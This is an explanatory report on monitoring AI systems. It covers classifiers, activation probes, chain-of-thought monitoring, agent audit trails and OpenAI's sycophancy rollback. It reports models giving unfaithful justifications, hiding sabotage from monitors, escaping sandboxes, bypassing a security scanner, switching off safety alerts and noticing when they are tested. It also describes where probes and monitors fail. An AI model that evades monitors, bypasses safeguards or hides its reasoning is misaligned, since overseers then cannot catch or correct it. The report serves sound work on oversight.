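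OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. An A/B test also looked good. In that test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no sycophancy evaluation. It decided to launch because the users in the trial had liked the model.

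Infrastructure metrics would have been even less informative, because a flattering answer arrives as quickly as a candid one and returns the same success code. OpenAI's account mentions no outage. The A/B test came closer to measuring what the answers said, but it measured whether people liked them, and people often like flattery.

The ratings were also flawed as a safeguard because OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same sort of feedback that it then used to judge the result. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Participants at the NIST workshops raised the general problem of training on a measure that is also used for evaluation. They referred to it as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to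 stop working once people use it as a target. The GPT-4o case shows that a system can adapt to a measure through training without being aware that it is monitored.

OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release, and by Sunday the fault was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. OpenAI had to judge the meaning of the model's responses to decide that the behaviour was unacceptable, and it then needed good administration to reverse the update safely. The rollback counts as control because its purpose was to stop harmful behaviour. If the update had only made ChatGPT slow, the same procedure would have been system administration.

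Google advises engineers never to trigger an alert just because "something seems a bit weird", except in security audits of narrow components. This is sensible for servers because it keeps false alarms rare. At OpenAI, though, testers' vague sense that something was off about an update turned out to be better evidence than the metrics, and the company concluded that it should have paid closer attention. One case can't establish how much weight such impressions deserve, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that proved harmless.

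The safety evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception had served more to track progress. The company now promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It was also adding sycophancy evaluations, and it planned to trial some updates with volunteers who would give direct feedback. In an earlier and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI made all these commitments within days of the rollback, so they are not evidence that the new checks work.

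Most of the changes concern testing before release, which is outside the monitoring of deployed systems, but what OpenAI learned from deployment determined what it would test for next time. Reliability engineers use a similar method. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the incident was a personality bug. Google expects a postmortem after every significant incident and considers postmortems especially valuable when the incident triggered no alert, because such incidents probably point to gaps in monitoring.

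### Older fields that also judge behaviour

Safety monitoring may be harder to distinguish from other kinds of monitoring than from system administration. Banks look for fraudulent payments, employers look for staff who abuse legitimate access, and online platforms look for posts that break their rules. People in these fields already have to judge what an action means, since a $900 payment leaves much the same record in the payment network whether the cardholder or a thief made it. A bank also cannot fully specify correct behaviour in advance, because an unusual purchase may only mean that the customer is on holiday. The people being monitored adapt too, as when fraudsters split large payments into small ones or users misspell forbidden words.

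Replacing "system" with "customer", "employee" or "user" in the four questions would put fraud detection, insider-threat monitoring and content moderation on the safety side. A critic could reasonably conclude that monitoring AI systems is a new application of established work. A separate category might even do harm if it led researchers to reinvent methods that banks have used for years.

The NIST report offers some support for this view. Rao and colleagues quote a paper by Kemell and others, who suspect that useful monitoring methods may exist in "relevant research that is simply framed differently". A workshop participant pointed out that finance has refined threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how) for finding indicators of harm, while other sectors are still working towards them. Neither remark shows that a particular method would transfer to AI, but both are good reasons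 to search more widely before calling a problem new. The four-question test can show that a project goes beyond system administration, but not that it is original.

The objection is most convincing for misuse. If a customer asks the coding agent to write malicious software, the opponent is a person, and the company's task closely resembles content moderation. The objection is weaker when the harm comes from the AI system itself. The nearest equivalent is then insider-threat monitoring, because an agent, like an employee, has legitimate access and does useful work most of the time.

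A company can do things with an AI agent that an employer cannot do with a person. It can read some of the model's internal activity, run the same task a thousand times on identical copies, withdraw a permission between two steps, or go back to an earlier version. These methods need their own research because experience investigating people offers little guidance on how to interpret a model's activations.

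Agents also create difficulties that employees do not. If a developer uses a monitor's verdicts in training, the model may get better at passing the monitor's checks without behaving any better. A bank doesn't face this problem when it blocks a fraudster, who may try something else but isn't retrained by the bank. A dishonest employee also usually has honest colleagues, whereas every copy of the coding agent runs on the same model, so a web page that misleads one copy may well mislead the others.

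These differences justify a separate category of research, but that research should still build on work in fraud detection, insider-threat monitoring and content moderation. A funder could ask each applicant to identify the closest existing method in those fields and explain what it would miss when the monitored party is an AI system.

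## Monitoring prompts, answers, reasoning and internal activations

A monitor that judges meaning can read the user's prompt, the model's answer, its chain of thought or its activations. (An agent's actions are another source of evidence, but judging them takes different methods.)

A monitor that reads the prompt can block a request before the model starts to answer. But the prompt often does not reveal the user's intent. For example, a request to find weaknesses in a login page may come from the page's owner or from an intruder. A monitor can also read the answer, which is what the user would receive, but only once the model has begun to produce it.

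### Classifiers for prompts and answers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers that screen for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the first version. The team started with a "constitution", a written account of which content is harmful and which is acceptable. It might, for example, allow questions about how vaccines work but forbid instructions for making a virus more contagious. The team used the constitution to generate many synthetic training examples, altered these to add variety, and used many harmless prompts and answers to reduce false alarms. If a new threat appears, the developers can amend the constitution and generate new examples.

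The 2025 system had one classifier that read the prompt before the model answered and another that read the answer as the model produced it, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that this protection required 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real customer traffic. At that rate, the software company's coding agent would refuse 3,800 of its million daily tasks, and at most 100 of those could be harmful.

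The two separate classifiers could also miss harmful answers, because an answer can look harmless to a classifier that never receives the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model now had to process the answers. They then reduced the compute by running a smaller monitor first, initially a classifier and later a probe.

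Anthropic compared the designs by having testers attack them. Each tester looked for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a rubric. An attack worked on a question if the answer scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. Attacks that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

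| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

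The lower cost is the best supported of these results. If the older pair adds about 23% to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 system did, the final design adds less than 1%. The refusal rate also fell, but probably by less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the final design's rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, although its own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

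The evidence on protection is weaker because it depends on few events. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they found one. This suggests an improvement over the older pair, but it can't show that the final design is safer than the two in the middle of the table. The team also changed the questions and the rewards partway through the series.

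In an estimated 1,736 hours, no tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final design. Participants in the reward programme had also found none against the two-classifier sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds such a method therefore depends heavily on who does the testing.

### Probes for activations

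A language model processes text in tokens and passes each token through a series of layers. Every layer produces a long list of activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. The function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the sum, z, into a score between 0 and 1, which the monitor compares with its threshold.

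Suppose there are only three activations, 0.5, 2 and −1, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.6. The sum is 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. A monitor would flag this text at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. A real probe works the same way with thousands of activations.

To train a probe, developers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations and adjust the probe's weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about eight billion operations per token, or some 21,000 times as many.

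A monitor is harder to train when it has to judge an answer that is still being generated. The label "harmful" applies to the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would raise the probe's score for that paragraph too. Anthropic's method concentrates on the positions where the probe's score is highest, so it barely penalizes the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score. It also averages the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a refusal. Each change made attacks less successful, and the two together worked best.

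The best probe let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests. It nearly matched a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, which suggests the activations contain some information a text classifier misses.

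However, a probe outputs only a number, so an engineer who receives a score of 0.97 still has to read the exchange to find out what happened.

### When inputs differ from the training data

Probes can fail badly on inputs unlike those in their training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not test probes on the model's answers. Such requests are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming.

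The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and then tested them on other kinds, including prompts of nearly a million tokens that were almost entirely computer code. A simple linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. It averaged its score over all the tokens, which diluted the harmful part. A 50-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one part in 18,000 to the average.

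Using only the highest-scoring tokens removes the dilution, but any harmless token can then cause a false alarm. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. The team chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

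At the software company, this kind of drift could start when engineers begin pasting whole repositories into their requests. A probe that had worked for months might then miss nearly every harmful prompt without triggering an error message.

Even with a better design, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model had reworded as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 14% and 21% respectively. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google nevertheless uses probes in the public versions of Gemini, which makes sense for a monitor that needs so little compute, provided that other safeguards back it up.

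### A cheap monitor before a costly one

Having a second language model check every exchange can double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first. Developers therefore run a cheap monitor on every exchange and send only some exchanges to an expensive one.

During a month-long trial of Anthropic's final design, a probe sent about 5.5% of production traffic to the text classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. A flag from the probe leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, so the developers can set its threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage.

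Google DeepMind's design applies two thresholds to a probe's score. The system accepts a prompt as harmless if the score is below the lower threshold, treats it as harmful if the score is above the upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash slightly outperformed it.

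The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The error measure also reflects Google's priorities, since it counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A company that worried more about missed attacks might prefer different thresholds.

In a staged design, the more expensive second monitor can only catch what the first stage passes on. Suppose a probe passes on 90 of the coding agent's 100 harmful tasks and the second monitor recognises 90% of those. The system catches 81. Even a perfect second monitor would raise that only to 90, so whoever tests the system should measure the probe's recall separately.

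OpenAI has added more stages, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Activation probes form the first layer, and reviewer models then examine reasoning and tool use. Investigating agents can read a full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. OpenAI tried the system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from a sandbox during a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In those records, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

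OpenAI expanded its monitoring after that incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar one. A case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Reading the chain of thought

To monitor reasoning, a developer gives a second model the first model's task and chain of thought, along with instructions on what to look for. The developer may also include the first model's actions and their results. The second model returns a verdict or a score.

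The chain of thought can reveal why a model did something. Suppose the coding agent deletes a failing test. It may have made a mistake, or the test may have been obsolete. But if the agent wrote in its reasoning that deleting the test was the quickest way to make the program look finished, the monitor has evidence of intent that the deletion alone would not provide. This evidence matters most for subtle misbehaviour such as sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs below its ability, because a sandbagging model's actions look much like an incapable model's.

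In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a model's chain of thought a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They recommended investing in it alongside other methods, because it misses some misbehaviour, and asked developers to consider how their decisions about a model might affect chain-of-thought monitorability.

A 2025 OpenAI study defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. To measure it, OpenAI has one model perform tasks while a second model, the monitor, answers questions about what the first did. In some tests, researchers add a hint to the task, and the monitor has to say whether the hint affected the answer. In others, the model solves mathematical problems that require certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In coding tasks,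 the monitor looks for signs of cheating.

The study found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) did not appear to reduce monitorability much at the scale then in use. It also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing when in use, which the researchers called a "monitorability tax".

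*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring a model's chain of thought. The model must reason in text and need that text to solve complex problems. People must be able to read the text, and it must reflect the model's actual reasoning. The monitor must be able to use the text to catch harmful behaviour. It should also do better with the text than with the model's actions alone, because otherwise there is little reason to preserve the text.

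Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about these five conditions. At least one company had reported on each condition, but none had reported on all five, and the companies' tests differ too much to compare directly. OpenAI has released test data and code that other developers could use, though some of its tests rely on private or restricted data.

### Whether the reasoning is faithful

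A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it may be unfaithful. In one, the model settles on an answer at once and then writes a plausible justification. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the answer.

A model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, even though the words do not reflect it. Researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether performance falls as expected. A model could also hide information in its choice or order of words, which is called steganography. If it did, rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning should make the model perform worse.

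Anthropic ran the hint test on two models in April 2025. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested, the models often wrote false justifications and left out the hint.

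These figures may exaggerate the problem. In a 2026 paper described in the same article, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a model needed its written reasoning to solve a problem and monitoring still failed. These are exceptions to the common view that a model can't easily hide reasoning it needs. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour and models of up to 31 billion parameters, so they do not establish how often monitoring fails in this way with dangerous behaviour or with the largest models.

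Access to a model's reasoning can also make a monitor perform worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, review records of simulated security work by another, GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame, the reviewer missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Convincing explanations may have led the reviewer to clear violations it would otherwise have flagged, or the two models, which are from the same family, may have had the same blind spots.

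OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the result, and in its own tests monitors have generally done much better with the reasoning than without it. Still, a deployer could guard against the problem at moderate cost by running one monitor on the actions alone and another on everything, and investigating when either flags something. This would produce more false alarms.

### Training against a monitor

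Training on a monitor's verdicts is especially risky when the monitor reads the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman, citing Baker and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), say that penalising a model for particular content in its chain of thought pressures it to hide bad intentions. If the coding agent loses reward whenever it writes that it will delete a test, it can avoid the penalty by leaving the test alone or by deleting it without saying so.

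The usual precaution is to hide the chain of thought from graders, the models that score a system's work during training. A grader that receives only the answer and the actions can't reward reasoning for looking innocent. This keeps the chain of thought useful as evidence, but the developer loses a direct way to correct bad reasoning.

OpenAI follows this practice but has made mistakes. During some of the training of its recent models, it accidentally gave graders access to reasoning it had meant to keep from them. OpenAI investigated and argued that the error had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. Redwood is a separate organisation, so its agreement adds some support, but it discussed the review with OpenAI staff and was assessing evidence that OpenAI had gathered.

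### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the measurements.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often wrote little or nothing before it acted, so the monitor had less evidence. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, much of the difference disappeared, but some remained. For example, an opinion attributed to the patient shifted Astra's answers to one set of health questions, but in its reasoning Astra gave what looked like an independent justification.

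Monitors that received only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. The gain was partly real, because in some tests Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. But in another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures and Astra hid them less skilfully. Monitors with access to everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse with Astra.

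Astra was also much better at controlling its own reasoning. OpenAI measures this by asking a model to solve a problem while following an arbitrary rule about its chain of thought, such as writing only in lower case. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra obeyed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Six months before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented the lack of this ability as reassuring. A model that intended to deceive a monitor would probably need such control, though having it doesn't mean a model is deceptive.

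In some tests, OpenAI told the model to secretly carry out sabotage during ordinary coding work. Astra evaded reasoning-only monitors much more often than Sol did. A monitor designed for the test, which read the full record, caught almost all of the sabotage. But OpenAI built that monitor for high recall with little concern for false alarms, so it may be impractical for routine use. The company's regular monitoring system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team.

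OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but there are now more such tasks. AISI's tests suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can complete without a chain of thought, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold.

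OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. But a model that is harder to monitor might receive fewer flags without behaving better. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This addresses the concern about test awareness better than the concern that Astra may be harder to monitor.

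The causes are still uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, and it doubts that architectural changes explain the model's greater control over its reasoning. Press reports said that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

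OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026, finds that models with certain architectures or better basic training (those that predict text more accurately) can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, which makes the 2025 finding about reinforcement learning look less reassuring. The researchers expect monitoring through reasoning to become harder as models become more capable, though they call both abilities (doing without written reasoning and controlling it) imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that, in some of the study's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

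Other developers have reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging to monitor than its earlier models, although the model's reasoning remained legible and the model had no more control over it than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on the institute's own pre-release tests and concludes that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

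OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse the change and is looking at alternatives, including monitoring activations. Probes are a natural candidate because they do not require the model to write anything down. But most of the evidence for them concerns harmful requests from users. Detecting a model's own bad intentions is a different task, and good labelled examples for it are scarce.

### Choosing among the four signals

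The choice of what to monitor often depends on access. A deployer that licenses a model can read its prompts and answers, but only whoever runs the model, either the developer or someone hosting an open-weight model, can access its activations. Access to reasoning varies by company. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic offered a setting that returns the raw chain of thought, while OpenAI gave customers only summaries. Google displayed the full reasoning in a console but did not pass it to customers' software, where an automatic monitor would need it. Developers have reasons to withhold raw reasoning, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out.

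If the software company built its coding agent on a licensed model, it could start by running classifiers on prompts and answers and reading the chain of thought where the model's developer provides it. It would have to rely on the developer for probes, and should ask whether the developer has tested them on inputs as long as a code repository.

| Signal | Added running cost | Speed | Access needed | Main weakness |
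|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Low to moderate, depending on the classifier's size | Before the answer begins | Text of the prompt | Intent is often unclear |
| Answer | Moderate, since the classifier runs throughout the answer | While the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway | Text of the answer, preferably with the prompt | Harm may be hard to recognise without context |
| Chain of thought | High if a capable model reads everything, lower in a staged design | Before an action if the system waits for the verdict, otherwise afterwards | Raw reasoning, which some developers withhold | The text may be missing, unfaithful or misleadingly persuasive |
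| Activations | Almost none for a linear probe | While the model runs | The model's internal computations | Accuracy can collapse on unfamiliar inputs, and a score explains nothing |

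## Monitoring agents' actions and patterns of use

An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable, so a monitor that judges one command at a time may miss it. Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent to speed up a set of tests. The agent pauses backups on the database server because they slow the tests down. It then switches the tests to the live customer database because the test database lacks a table they need. When the tests finish, the agent runs the usual clean-up script, which empties whichever database the tests used. The company loses its customer data and has no recent backup.

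Programmers routinely pause backups, change test settings and run clean-up scripts, and the agent has safely run the same clean-up command hundreds of times. To recognise the danger, a monitor has to connect that command with the two earlier steps, which may have happened hours before.

Stricter checks on single commands would not help much, because false alarms add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless commands, and its errors are independent, a harmless task with 50 commands has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of at least one false alarm. At a million harmless tasks a day, about 49,000 would be flagged, and the monitor might still miss all three commands that emptied the database.

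Someone can also spread misuse across many accounts. A single customer's request for a list of search keywords about mattresses looks harmless. But if 300 new accounts ask for the same list in one afternoon, somebody may be running a spam operation, and only comparing the accounts would reveal it.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes why the company suspended internal use of a persistent model. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered.

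In one case, OpenAI was evaluating the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its work to GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it and adopted its method.

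Submitting work to a contest is normal for a coding agent. It was wrong here because of an earlier instruction and a restriction the model had bypassed. A monitor that saw only the submission would have missed both.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the servers that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then found a way past the scanner and said, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was doing so. A monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions can scrutinize attempts more closely after one has been blocked, which a scanner that checks each action separately cannot do.

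After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and made sessions easier for users to inspect. The main addition was a monitor that reads the agent's trajectory, the full record of its steps so far, for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

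Leaving that decision to the user has an advantage because the user knows what the task was meant to achieve. But a user who wants the work finished also has a reason to dismiss the alert. OpenAI doesn't report how often users resumed a paused session, or whether anyone checked their decisions.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, only inside the company and with monitoring still in place. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

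The evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI reports neither recall nor a false positive rate, although it says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The model did not always repeat its original misbehaviour in the replay, so chance could explain part of the improvement. The absence of observed circumventions in the weeks since then is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any that the monitor missed might have gone unnoticed. One of the misses that OpenAI rated as low-severity was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop, but it timed out and did no damage.

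Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomed the decision to take the model down but warned against patching one problem after another, which he compared to sitting on a time bomb. The objection applies most clearly to the new tests, because OpenAI built them from failures it had already seen. It applies less to the trajectory monitor, which looks for any attempt to get around a limit and could in principle catch one that nobody anticipated.

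### Following a task from start to finish

Reading whole trajectories takes a lot of computing. A monitor that rereads the trajectory so far after each step of a 200-step task processes 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 step records. Rereading only after every 20 steps reduces this to 1,100, but the agent can then take up to 20 steps between checks.

The layered monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026 makes a compromise of this kind. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a reviewer model checks the company's most advanced training runs and its internal coding traffic at the end of each turn. It also checks whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This timing is sensible because details left out of the summary no longer appear in the text the agent is working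 from. OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes. The model that submitted its work to GitHub took an hour to get out of its sandbox, so at least one such check would have run during that time.

The reviewer reads only recent activity, so the agents that investigate its flags have to reconstruct the full sequence. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* adds that, for sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. Network records are useful because they don't depend on the agent's own description of what it did. If the transcript mentions a local test but the network log shows a connection to an outside address, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

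Monitoring helps only when it is running. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident began during internal security evaluations run without its misbehaviour monitors active. The company now monitors every evaluation and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. No outside body has published a validation of the monitoring system.

### What an audit trail must hold

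Reconstructing a sequence of actions requires a record of inputs, tool calls, the parameters of each call, results, reasoning and human approvals. The inputs include the engineer's request and everything the agent reads during the task, because an instruction hidden on a web page can redirect work that began innocently. A tool call is often hard to interpret without its parameters. In the database example, the agent ran a routine script, and the harm came from the database name it supplied.

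Investigators need to see a command's result as well as the command itself, because the command may fail. An investigator who saw only the command would think that OpenAI's model had stopped all those processes. A model's written reasoning can help investigators distinguish a mistake from a deliberate act, although it may not reflect why the model acted.

Approvals are easy to overlook when monitoring agents because people give them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. If an engineer approved the change of database, the trail should show who approved it and what the agent had told that person. An engineer asked only "Use the complete database for this test?" might agree without knowing that it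 is the live customer database and that the script will empty it.

One well-designed log entry can serve both an administrator and a safety analyst. The following entry might record the moment the coding agent emptied the database.

| Field | Entry | Use to an administrator | Use to a safety analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11, lasting 4.1 seconds | Finds slow steps | Puts the act in order |
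| Task and step | Task 48213, step 31 | Groups related errors | Leads back to the paused backups at step 4 |
| Agent | Coding agent, version 7.2 | Links faults to a release | Shows which other tasks ran on the same version |
| Acting for | Engineer 5521 | Identifies whom to contact | Shows who gave the instructions |
| Scope | Test repository and all databases on server 4 | Checks that access works | Reveals that the agent had more access than it needed |
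| Tool call and parameters | Clean-up script, target: live customer database | Allows a repeat of the command when looking for a fault | Shows what the act would affect |
| Result | Success, 212,000 records deleted | Confirms completion | Measures the harm |
| Reasoning | The tests have finished, so the usual clean-up should run | Rarely needed | Suggests a mistake rather than sabotage |
| Approval | None required | Explains why the step did not wait | Shows where a check was missing |

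An administrator searching only for errors would miss this entry because the script succeeded. Every entry also includes the task number, so that the analyst can easily get from step 31 to step 4.

An audit trail also has to resist tampering by intruders, employees and the agent itself. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system while working on two coding tasks. An agent with access to a whole server may be able to change the log files on it, so the company should immediately send each log entry to a separate store where the agent's credentials don't let it edit or delete entries.

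The company can make later changes detectable with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data and that changes if the data change. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the text of entry n, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. If somebody rewrites entry 4, the fingerprints of entries 4 through 31 all change. An investigator with a safe copy of the latest fingerprint will find that it no longer matches. This method can reveal changes to existing entries, but not actions that the software never recorded.

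### Logging in law and in technical standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, help the developer monitor the system after it goes on the market, and allow the deployer to monitor its operation. The requirement applies from December 2027 at the earliest, and an ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

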